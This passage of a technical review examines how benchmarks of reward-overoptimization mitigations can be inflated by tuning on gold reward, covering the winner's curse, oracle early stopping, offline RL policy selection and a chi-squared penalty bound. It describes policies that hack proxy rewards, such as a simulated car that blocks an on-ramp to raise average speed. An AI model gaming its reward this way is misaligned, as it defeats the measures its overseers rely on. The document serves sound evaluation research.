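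In an online forum discussion of the paper, one reader had expected a KL penalty and early stopping to have different effects, and pointed out that the proxy curves did differ. The two kinds of training must therefore produce different policies that the gold model happens to score equally. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same KL distance and that the extra steps "do something weird". Asked whether the researchers had quantified the match, Gao replied that they had only observed that the gold curves overlap. The effect had appeared in other environments but sometimes failed to appear with other hyperparameters, and the researchers were less confident in it than in their other results.

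*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws the same distinction between reward and behaviour. It accepts that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold, but notes that the higher proxy reward means the penalized model has learned a different policy. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. That would mean the penalty raises gold reward at a given KL distance, which Gao and colleagues did not find in their setting.

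If their result holds in a given experiment, tuning the KL coefficient on gold reward is equivalent to letting an oracle stop the run. With the constants used earlier, the best coefficient would show a 63% gain over no penalty (1.36 against 0.83). All of that gain would come from the choice of coefficient, because the penalty would not have changed the curve. A developer who had to guess the coefficient might get most of the gain, or might choose one so large that the policy barely improved and ended up below 0.83.

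If Lambert is right about a particular setup, some of the gain comes from the penalty and would survive a less well-informed choice. Plotting gold reward against KL distance for both methods would test this. A mitigation improves on a well-chosen stopping point only if it raises the curve, rather than just moving the policy along it. Dai and colleagues' method appears to raise it, since its gold reward kept rising at distances where that of penalized policies had begun to decline. Their explanation is that a limit on KL distance keeps the policy near its starting point, but the region where the reward model is reliable has a different shape, which their method follows more closely.

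The plot works best when both methods use the same training algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-*n* sampling for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL distance to compare the two.

### The best of several noisy scores

A gold model gives the same answer the same score every time, but the gold score of a training run is still noisy because it depends on the test prompts and the run's random seed. When researchers keep the setting with the highest score, they tend to keep one whose random errors raised its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes it as an upward bias in the winning candidate's observed performance.

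The size of the bias is easy to work out when the settings are all equally good. Suppose that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error $\sigma$. The best of $m$ scores then exceeds the true value by $\kappa_m \sigma$ on average, where $\kappa_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Values calculated by Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, give the following after rescaling:

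| Number of equally good settings | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings tried, so most of it comes from the first few. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 in gold reward, the best of five settings looks 0.06 better than it is, and the best of 20 looks 0.09 better.

Real settings are seldom equally good, and differences between them reduce the bias because the winner then wins partly on merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers this case. If the true qualities of the settings are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by

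$$\kappa_m\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

If the settings do not truly differ ($s = 0$), this reduces to $\kappa_m\sigma$. With five settings, the overstatement shrinks from 1.16σ to 0.37σ when the true differences are three times the size of the noise. The winner is then truly better than the average setting by about 3.3σ, so most of the measured improvement is real.

Hu and Tang tested a version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. The researchers compared the gain on those questions with the gain on 600 held-out questions. For changes accepted in the first round, the small set overstated the gain by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions and 3.2 points with 64. The predictions were 9.0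 and 3.8. Some predictions were further off, and in one setting the overstatement was 12.9 points when the prediction was 7.0. The predictions therefore give a reasonable idea of the typical bias but can't be used to correct an individual result.

A drop on retesting isn't always caused by the winner's curse. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes two automated searches for reward functions to train reinforcement learning agents. Each search scored its candidates on three random seeds per task, and the researchers retested three finalists from each on ten fresh seeds. The scores of all three finalists from one search fell by 0.10 to 0.18, as the winner's curse predicts, but those of all three from the other rose by 0.02 to 0.11, which it does not predict. The paper offers the change of seeds as a competing explanation. With so few finalists, luck in the retest can be as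 large as luck in the selection.

Researchers usually score every setting on the same prompts, which helps keep this bias small in gold-reward experiments. An easy set of prompts then raises all the scores together and doesn't favor any one setting. If the errors of any two settings have correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which halves it at a correlation of 0.75. Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect of sharing questions when choosing among eight configurations of one language model with a budget of 64 questions. On a benchmark of academic questions, the winner's measured accuracy was too high by 3.1 points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each got eight questions of its own. Part of that difference arises because each configuration answered eight times as many questions in the shared design.

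The other feature is that gold scores take little compute, so researchers can use enough prompts to make that source of noise tiny. Noise from the random seed of each training run remains, because shared prompts don't cancel it. Coste and colleagues averaged their main PPO results over three seeds but used a single seed for their other PPO figures, because they saw little variance between seeds. If such low variance is typical, the winner's curse adds much less to a mitigation's measured benefit than the choice of stopping point does.

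The two effects also respond differently to a retest. Retraining the winning setting with a new seed and scoring it on new prompts removes, on average, the part of its score that came from luck, but not the part that came from finding the peak. That part remains because the setting really is better, but a developer without gold reward would not have known to choose it. A study can therefore follow the recommended practice of reporting final scores on fresh prompts and seeds and still have gold-reward leakage.

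### More settings mean more gold scores

New mitigations often have more settings than their baselines. Ordinary PPO with a KL penalty has one coefficient to tune, while an uncertainty-weighted ensemble with a KL penalty also has a variance weight. If researchers try five coefficients for each method, and four variance weights with each coefficient for the ensemble, the ensemble gets 20 gold scores and PPO gets five. Suppose the two methods are equally good and no setting makes any difference. On average, the ensemble's best score will be too high by 1.87σ and PPO's by 1.16σ, so the ensemble will seem to lead by about 0.7σ.

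Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of contest in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed AdvPO.) They gave each of two systems several configurations, all with a true accuracy of 59.6%, and scored the configurations on 500 questions. Reporting the best score overstated accuracy by 2.3 points with five configurations and by 3.7 points with 20. The standard error of a single score (σ) is about 2.2 points, so the 1.4-point difference is about 0.6σ. This is slightly below 0.7σ because the configurations answered the same questions.

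The effect on rankings was larger than these differences might suggest. Against a rival with three configurations, a system won 48% of the time when it also had three, 86% when it had 20, and 94% when it had 50. When each system answered its own set of questions, a system with 20 configurations beat one with five in 70.7% of trials. The systems were identical, so none of these wins reflected a real difference in quality.

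Giving both methods the same number of gold scores removes most of the inflation, because their biases are then about equal and mostly cancel out. Matching the number of training runs is not enough, since each run can supply many gold scores. A researcher who checks gold reward at 15 checkpoints in each of 20 runs is choosing the best of 300 scores. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run are nearly the same policy, so the 300 scores are equivalent to far fewer than 300 independent chances, but still more than 20.

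A larger search also raises the chance of finding the real peak. Suppose the baseline's nearest available coefficient takes the policy to 1.5 times the best $d$. Its gold reward is then 11% below its own peak, according to the reinforcement learning formula. If the new method has a finer grid and lands on its peak, it gains an advantage from the grid alone. Removing this advantage requires a finer search for the baseline. Extra seeds will not help, since both scores are accurate.

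### When leakage does no harm, and when it hides a benefit

Leakage does not always favour the new method. Let $N$ be the gold reward of the new method and $B$ that of the baseline. Each has a reported value, from the experiment, and a deployed value, which a developer would get by choosing the settings without gold reward. The experiment overstates the new method's advantage by

$$(N_{\text{reported}} - N_{\text{deployed}}) - (B_{\text{reported}} - B_{\text{deployed}})$$

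Tuning on gold reward inflates the measured benefit when it helps the new method more than the baseline. This is likely when the new method is sensitive to its settings, as Moskovitz and colleagues' method was when they changed its thresholds by 10%.

The measured benefit is also likely to be inflated when the experiment gives the baseline worse settings than a developer would choose. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary proxy reward model with one fine-tuned to give cautious scores, training policies against each with and without a KL penalty. Policies trained on the ordinary proxy performed much better with the penalty, while those trained on the cautious model performed well without it, even at a large KL distance. Any study that omits the baseline's KL penalty will therefore overstate its mitigation's benefit by including some of the gain that an ordinary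 penalty would have provided.

If every reasonable value of a setting gives about the same gold reward, as Coste and colleagues found for their variance weight, tuning on gold reward works no better than a developer's guess. The only inflation left is the winner's curse, which a retest on fresh seeds removes on average.

Leakage also can't create a false winner when the new method's worst setting beats the baseline's best, because no choice of settings would reverse the ranking. Coste and colleagues' sweep supports a weaker claim. It compared ensembles and single models at equal KL penalties, so its ranking holds for a developer who uses one penalty for both methods.

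The expression is negative when the baseline is more sensitive than the mitigation, and leakage then hides a benefit. Suppose the mitigation that scores 1.30 does so wherever the run stops. If the experimenters use gold reward to choose the stopping point for both methods, the baseline gets its peak of 1.36 and the mitigation appears to be 4% worse. But if a developer without gold reward is equally likely to stop the baseline at 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the best $d$, the baseline's average gold reward is 1.14 and the mitigation is 14% better.

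This error affects mitigations that aim for stability the most, because their main advantage is that nobody has to find the peak. Giving the baseline an equal search is the usual standard of fairness, but it only shows which method has the higher peak. A developer also needs to know how much of each peak can be reached without a gold model.

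## How large is the inflation where it has been measured?

No study appears to have tuned a mitigation for reward overoptimization both with and without gold reward and reported the difference. Such a study would need little beyond what researchers already record, since several published experiments include the full gold curves and lack only the choice a developer would have made without seeing them. For now, the evidence consists of a few partial measurements on overoptimization and some more complete ones from fields that have the same problem under other names.

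### Partial measurements on overoptimization

The gap is probably small in some settings. For example, fixing the KL coefficient at 0.01 would have matched the oracle in nearly all of Coste and colleagues' PPO comparisons.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes how to choose settings without gold reward. The method has two strength settings. A detector estimates how often the policy's answers are statistical outliers, which is a sign that the policy is exploiting the reward model. The outlier probability rose late in training when either setting was below 0.1, so a developer would choose at least 0.1 for both. The detector's readings don't show how much gold reward this choice gives up.

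The gain from letting an oracle choose the stopping point is easiest to measure in best-of-*n* sampling, where one pool of scored answers gives the gold reward at every *n*. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter language model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions, and used correctness as the gold reward. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it, which gave 16 curves of correctness against *n*.

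They found one clear decline, which occurred when a reward model called Tulu scored answers to competition problems without seeing the questions. The answers it chose were most often correct at *n* = 4, and by *n* = 256 they were correct 6.0 percentage points less often (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The researchers widened this interval because they picked the peak after looking at the data. When Tulu could see the questions, its peak moved to *n* = 64 and the decline after it was no longer statistically clear.

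Compared with using all 256 answers, an oracle would therefore have improved the result by six points in one condition and by little or nothing in most of the others. The condition with the large gap is also artificial, since few people would hide the question from a reward model.

Gui and colleagues also tested a selection procedure on public data, with 32 answers per prompt and 65 pairs of task and reward model. They split the labelled data in half. If the four highest-scoring answers in the first half were correct less often than an average answer, they used that half to choose a cap on *n*, then measured the cap's effect on the second half. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. The cap relies on true labels, so the selection is not gold-free, but the second half gives an estimate free of the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025)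 also uses true reward to set *n*, in a one-time calibration that its algorithm requires.

The closest available estimate of how much true reward is lost by choosing when to stop without measuring it comes from much smaller systems. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used grid mazes and randomly generated decision problems, which are small enough to calculate a policy's true reward exactly. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the truth, and blended them to make proxies at varying distances from it. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases as the proxy was optimized harder.

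They then derived a stopping rule from the geometry of the problem. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when further gains in the proxy could lower the true reward. The rule provably avoids the decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Much of that loss probably comes from runs that would never have declined, since the rule has no way to distinguish them and applies the same caution to every run.

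These percentages shouldn't be applied to language models, because the rewards were random rather than learned from preferences. A less cautious rule might also lose less on average while sometimes overshooting. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a rule without gold reward lands near the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, stopping at half the best distance loses 15% of the peak gold reward, which is toward the low end of this range.

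*EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping signals in simulated training jobs, some of which overoptimize. A detector based on downstream evaluation scores was right about 98% of the runs it flagged, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. Of two simpler rules, stopping after a fixed share of training and stopping when the loss levelled off, one stopped far too many healthy runs and the other caught about half as many bad runs as the detector. The study measured detection and computing time, so its results can't be converted into gold reward, and nobody has yet checked them on real training runs.

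### Stopping on true labels in weak-to-strong training

The best direct comparison of oracle and gold-free stopping comes from a different kind of training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new data, and trained a large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a large model on true labels to provide a ceiling for the student's performance.

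Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 25%. Each additional point of student accuracy then adds five points of PGR.

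When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. The student was learning to copy the supervisor's mistakes. This resembles the curve of gold reward under overoptimization, with weak labels in place of the proxy. Burns and colleagues measured how much better the student would be if someone stopped training at the best point according to the true labels:

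| Task | Alternative to stopping on true labels | Gain in PGR from true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Training to the end | About 5 points |
| Language tasks | Training to the end | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping on weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, large gap between models | Stopping on weak labels | 15 points |
| The same, with a confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | About 5 points |

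Comparing the second and third rows gives an estimate of the inflation. Stopping on weak labels, which a real supervisor could do, gained about 5 points over training to the end, while stopping on true labels gained 15. Reporting the 15-point gain as the benefit of early stopping would have made the benefit look about three times as large as it was. The estimate is rough because the figures are aggregated over many pairs of models.

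Burns and colleagues did not make that claim. They called stopping on true labels "cheating" and wrote that it "does not constitute a valid method". Their setup assumes a supervisor who has no true labels, so a stopping rule that uses them doesn't test what such a supervisor could achieve. They presented the result as evidence that students overfit to weak labels and that better stopping rules might help. They also noted that their best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations were noisy, which is another instance of the winner's curse.

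The last two rows concern a mitigation called the confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the stopping point matter less. If researchers had used true labels to decide when to stop training, then for large gaps between supervisor and student, the ordinary student would have gained about 15 points and the student with the confidence loss only about 5. This leakage would have made the measured benefit of the loss about 10 points too small, though the benefit was large enough to remain clear.

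Elsewhere in the same work, oracle stopping contributed to a higher PGR for reward modelling. The researchers first trained the student on the text of the answers without the preference labels, which added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR. Combined with stopping on true labels, this gave a PGR of 30% to 40%, which would put reward modelling on a level with their other tasks. They called the stopping a cheat in the same passage, but anyone who quotes only the 30% to 40% leaves out that a supervisor without true labels could not be sure of reaching it.

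Later work supports the shape of the curve more than the size of the gain. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a simplified theoretical version of weak-to-strong training. In its experiments, the student's accuracy often fell after an early phase and settled at or below its supervisor's. However, it also proves that early stopping is not always necessary with finite data. It does not re-measure the gains of 5 and 15 points, and no other study seems to have done so.

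Another reason to be cautious about applying these numbers to reward overoptimization is that the student in this experiment learns from a fixed set of labels, whereas a reinforcement learning policy generates its own answers and can learn to produce ones that the reward model overrates. The decline after the peak may therefore be steeper, and stopping where the oracle indicates may give a larger advantage.

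### Domain generalization

Researchers in domain generalization train a classifier on data from several sources, such as photographs and sketches, and test it on a source left out of training, such as paintings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared three ways of choosing settings. Two used only the training sources, and the third, called an oracle, used data from the test source. They limited the oracle to the final version of each trained model, so it could not be used to choose when to stop training.

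They reported results under each rule separately and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as methods designed for the problem. They concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The same could be said of a mitigation for overoptimization whose developers do not explain how to choose its KL coefficient.

### Offline reinforcement learning and the cost of a live trial

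The most detailed measurements come from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed log of past decisions and their rewards. It is meant for uses such as robotics or health care, where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. But researchers usually have a simulator, and many train policies with a range of settings, run them all in the simulator and report the best. A live trial in this field corresponds to a gold score.

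Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether logged data alone are enough to choose among trained policies. They used ten simulated control tasks, including one in which a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom runs along a corridor using its own camera. For each task, they trained 256 policies with three algorithms, varying settings such as network size, learning rate and number of training steps. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual performance, a total of 25,600 episodes per task.

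They then tried to rank the policies without those runs. Each policy comes with a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of an action in a given situation, so they scored each policy by a critic's average estimate for the starting situations. They did this with the critic from the policy's own training, and also with fitted Q-evaluation, which freezes the finished policy and trains a new critic for it on the same logs.

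How well this worked depended on the algorithm. Two of the three, BC and CRR, keep the policy close to the behaviour in the logs. For these, the fresh critic's ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks. The third, D4PG, trains the policy to maximise its critic's ratings without constraining it to stay near the data. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's critics rated its policies the best of all, although those policies were the worst. A fresh critic reduced the overestimates but did not remove them.

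D4PG's failure resembles reward overoptimization. Its critic acts as the proxy reward, and the policy that exploits the critic most gets the best score. If the resemblance holds, gold-free selection should work best for mitigations that keep the policy near its starting point and worst for long runs with a weak KL penalty, where developers need it most.

Paine and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost when the critic ranks policies imperfectly. They compared the best of the critic's five top-rated policies with the best policy in the whole set. For BC and CRR the difference was generally small and often close to zero. This is encouraging, but finding the best of the five means running them all live, which amounts to gold evaluation of five policies.

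Fitted Q-evaluation also has settings that must be chosen. Paine and colleagues used the defaults from an existing program and called choosing better ones an open problem. They varied only the number of training steps, and the results were fairly insensitive to it. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that evaluation methods of this kind usually need live tuning. If so, the leakage has moved to an earlier stage.

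### Expected performance for a given number of trials

Gold-reward budgets range from none to unlimited, and a method can look good at one budget and bad at another. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) demonstrates this with a measure adapted from one that Dodge and colleagues proposed for language processing in 2019. The measure estimates how good a policy one should expect after picking *k* settings at random, trying each one live and keeping the best.

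Suppose that a researcher has tried $N$ settings and sorted their scores from worst to best as $V_1 \le V_2 \le \dots \le V_N$. If the *k* picks are random and may repeat, the expected score of the best pick is

$$E_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

The bracketed term is the chance that setting $i$ is the best of the *k* picks. The formula needs no extra training runs because it reuses scores from a search the researcher has already run.

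Consider two mitigations with five settings each. Method A has gold rewards of −0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, and method B has 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. For *k* = 2, the weights on the five scores are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. Method A's expected score is then 22.2/25, or 0.89, and method B's is 25.5/25, or 1.02. Other budgets work the same way:

| Settings tried (*k*) | Method A | Method B |
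|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.09 |

A paper that reported only the best setting of each method would favor A, 1.4 to 1.1. A developer who has to guess a setting would do much better on average with B. The two methods are about equal at three trials. If no setting is tried twice, as would be the case in practice, A leads more clearly at three trials (1.17 to 1.06), but B still leads at one and two.

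The formula assumes that each trial reveals a setting's true quality, so the winner's curse can inflate its results. It also assumes random picks, although a developer with some idea of sensible values would do better.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the measure to published results from other researchers. The figures below are for a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop, and the units are the simulator's reward:

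| Algorithm | One policy tried | Three | Eight | Full search | Settings in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 15 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |

In the full-search column, which is the one usually reported, CQL beats behavioural cloning (BC), which copies the actions in the log, by 30%. With one trial the two are almost equal, and with three BC is ahead. CQL's lead comes from its best settings, which a team with few live trials would probably not find. The order of CRR and BREMEN also depends on the number of trials, with CRR ahead at up to four and BREMEN ahead from eight.

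In these data, the full-search score exceeds the one-trial score by 21% for BC, 60% for CQL and 103% for BREMEN. The gain may owe little to luck, since better settings do produce better policies. It shows how much a large gold budget improves the score, and it varies too much between algorithms to be subtracted as a standard correction.

Part of CQL's advantage also came from a search over ten times as many settings as were tried for behavioural cloning (BC). To remove this difference, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared three algorithms with equal searches on simulations of building energy management, stock trading and industrial control. BC was again competitive when few live trials were available. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov caution that the measure depends only on the best policy found and leaves out the damage a bad one could do when tried, which matters in fields such as health care and autonomous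 driving.

In language models, the counterpart of behavioural cloning is the untrained policy or a run with a large KL penalty. Either one gives up some potential gain for a result that hardly depends on tuning. Published tables for mitigations rarely report results for a single tuning trial.

### Choosing with no live trials

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared ways of using the logs to decide which policies to try, and found no clear winner. When only a few live trials were available, picking policies at random sometimes matched or beat all of these methods. This is less encouraging than Paine and colleagues' result, and the tasks, the algorithms or the settings of the evaluation methods may explain the difference.

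Theory gives some reason to expect such mixed results. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, picking the best policy from logs takes as much data as estimating how good a policy is. Selection only requires ranking the policies, but no method can use that to reduce the data needed in every problem, though less data can be enough when the problem meets extra conditions.

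Fellows and colleagues tested one promising approach, called TOReL, which trains several models on the logs to predict the outcome and reward of each action. The researchers choose the models' settings by how well the models predict the logged data and how much they disagree with one another, aiming to keep the two kinds of error about equal. They then run each candidate policy inside the models, record its median total reward, and select the policy settings with the highest median. They use the median only to rank the candidates because they do not trust it as a forecast of real reward.

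TOReL was applied to four algorithms on a range of datasets, for a total of 28 tuning tasks. On 18 of them, the median correlated strongly (above 0.5) and significantly with the true result. On the ten tasks where older evaluation methods could also be run, TOReL met that standard on six, fitted Q-evaluation on four, and three other methods on one, one and none. On every dataset, the settings TOReL chose did at least as well as those chosen by the older methods. The comparison has no error bars because repeating about 2,000 experiments would have been impractical.

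So even the best of these methods lacked a clear signal on about a third of the tasks, and a developer would not know which ones. TOReL also has an advantage over preference training because its models learn directly from logs of the true rewards for the actions taken. The nearest equivalent in preference training is a set of noisy human comparisons.

To measure how many live trials TOReL replaces by choosing settings from logs alone, Fellows and colleagues compared it with a live tuner that runs candidate policies in the environment and gradually concentrates on the best. The tuner comes from a 2025 proposal for cleaner evaluation in the field. To match TOReL's settings, it needed about 5,000 and 7,700 live samples on two tasks with a simulated hand, 16,000 on a running task and 36,000 on the hopping robot. On a walking task, it did not match them within the allowed budget.

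## Can a mitigation be tuned without any true reward?

Some researchers have tried to set a mitigation's strength without recorded true rewards, using theory, the policy's own answers or the reward model instead. Worst-case ensembles avoid part of the problem because they have no penalty weight to tune.

All of these methods need to be checked for circularity. Researchers can legitimately validate a warning signal against gold reward or a substitute judge such as GPT-4. But the argument is circular if they also use those scores to choose the signal's threshold or the mitigation's strength, then present the result as evidence that developers don't need the scores.

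### A penalty weight from a correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a penalty whose weight depends on one unknown, the correlation $r$ between the proxy reward and the true reward, measured on the initial policy's answers. People usually choose a proxy because it looks good on ordinary answers, but the correlation breaks down when training pushes the policy towards unusual ones.

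To derive the penalty, put both rewards on the same scale by subtracting the initial policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Call the results $\tilde Z$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward. Under the initial policy, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and $r$ is the average of their product. The proxy then splits into two parts:

$$\tilde Z = rZ + W$$

The remainder $W$ is the proxy's error. Under the initial policy it averages zero, is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-r^2$. Training may raise this average by moving the policy towards answers that the proxy overrates. The question is how far the average can rise.

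The answer depends on how much the policy has changed, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $W$ under the trained policy is at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Substituting this into the equation for $\tilde Z$ gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

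$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Z] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

A developer can compute everything on the right except $r$ without true reward, and can therefore maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The penalty's weight is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, or 0.60 standard deviations when $r$ is 0.8 and 0.87 when $r$ is 0.5.

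Splitting the true reward instead, into $r$ times the proxy plus a remainder, gives another valid bound with a weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which is 0.75 at $r = 0.8$ and 1.73 at $r = 0.5$. This bound is less useful because the standardized proxy gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any weight above 1, such as the one at $r = 0.5$, therefore makes the guaranteed improvement negative for every policy that differs from the initial one.

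The $\chi^2$ divergence penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If training makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, its term in the average is about 6.9 for KL and 999 for $\chi^2$.

The guarantee also covers only reward hacking, which Laidlaw and colleagues define as ending with less true reward than the initial policy had. A policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above its starting value does not count. A positive bound therefore protects against ending up worse than the initial policy, but it does not locate the peak that an oracle would find.

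### How cautious the bound is

Best-of-*n* sampling shows what a developer would give up by relying on the bound. Drawing *n* answers and keeping the best has a chi-squared divergence of $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$. For a single prompt with normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8, the bound gives the following, with gains in standard deviations:

| Answers drawn (*n*) | Proxy gain | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Guaranteed true gain |
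|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 3.91 | −0.34 |

The guarantee is highest at five or six answers and disappears above 21, so a developer who followed it would stop at five or six. But if the two rewards were jointly normal, the actual gain would be 0.8 times the proxy gain and would keep growing with *n*. Stopping at six answers would then capture only about a third of the gain available at 12,500, where Coste and colleagues still saw little overoptimization with clean labels.

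The bound is this cautious because it covers the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. A developer can't rule that case out from $r$ alone, but may be giving up a lot to avoid an outcome that would not have happened.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any correlation below 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy raises the bound above zero. They therefore rely on experiments to show that the bound is useful in practice.

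### The price of knowing *r*

This method reduces the need for gold-reward data but does not eliminate it, because estimating the correlation requires true reward scores for a sample of the initial policy's answers. A developer collects these scores once, before training, and can reuse the estimate for any number of runs.

If rewards are normally distributed, 100 scored answers would estimate a correlation of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.04. The true correlation could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.87, which corresponds to a penalty weight from 0.68 down to 0.49 standard deviations. Random rater errors would lower the estimated correlation on average and so raise the weight, which is the safer direction.

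Preference data do not provide this correlation directly, because people usually compare answers instead of scoring them. Numerical scores can be used to bound it, because Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$ if the reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the variance of the true reward. For example, an error of 20% of the variance implies a correlation of at least 0.8. The reward model must not have trained on these scores, and they must use the same scale as its output.

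Rare exploits are harder to handle than ordinary sampling error. In the earlier invented prompt with a dull answer, a good one and one that exploits the proxy, the initial policy gives the exploit, whose gold reward is −1, only 1% of the time. The correlation is 0.83, which gives a penalty weight of 0.29. The policy that maximizes the penalized proxy gives the good answer 94% of the time and the exploit 6%, for an average gold reward of 0.89. No KL coefficient gives an average above 0.69, even when an oracle chooses it.

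If the developer estimates the correlation from 50 scored answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them is the exploit. In that case the estimated correlation is 1, because the proxy and gold rewards agree perfectly on the other two possible answers, and the penalty weight is zero. The trained policy then gives the exploit every time, and gold reward falls to −1. With 300 scored answers, the chance of missing the exploit is 5%, and seeing it once would be enough to keep gold reward at about 0.8.

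A real reward model may have exploits much rarer than one answer in 100, and no sample of practical size would contain them. A sensible developer would therefore assume a lower correlation than the sample suggests. In this example, assuming 0.5 would raise the gold reward slightly, to 0.92, but the best-of-*n* calculation shows that such caution can also reduce the gold reward considerably.

### How the researchers set the weight

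In their own experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used the formula to choose a range of weights rather than a single weight. The range ran from 1 down to 0.01 times the proxy's standard deviation, and they extended it to 0.0001 for language models. For each penalty, they trained five seeds at every weight and reported the median true reward at the best weight. This is oracle selection, applied equally to every penalty. The main comparison has no result for the weight that the formula would give.

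The full sweeps partly make up for this. One experiment simulates cars merging onto a highway. The proxy is the average speed of all the cars, and the true reward is a short average commute. A policy trained on the proxy alone learns to stop a car on the on-ramp, so that traffic on the highway moves quickly while the cars behind it wait forever. The table gives results for the chi-squared penalty, with the correlation at which the formula would give each weight:

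| Weight (multiple of the proxy's standard deviation) | Matching correlation | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | 0.29 |

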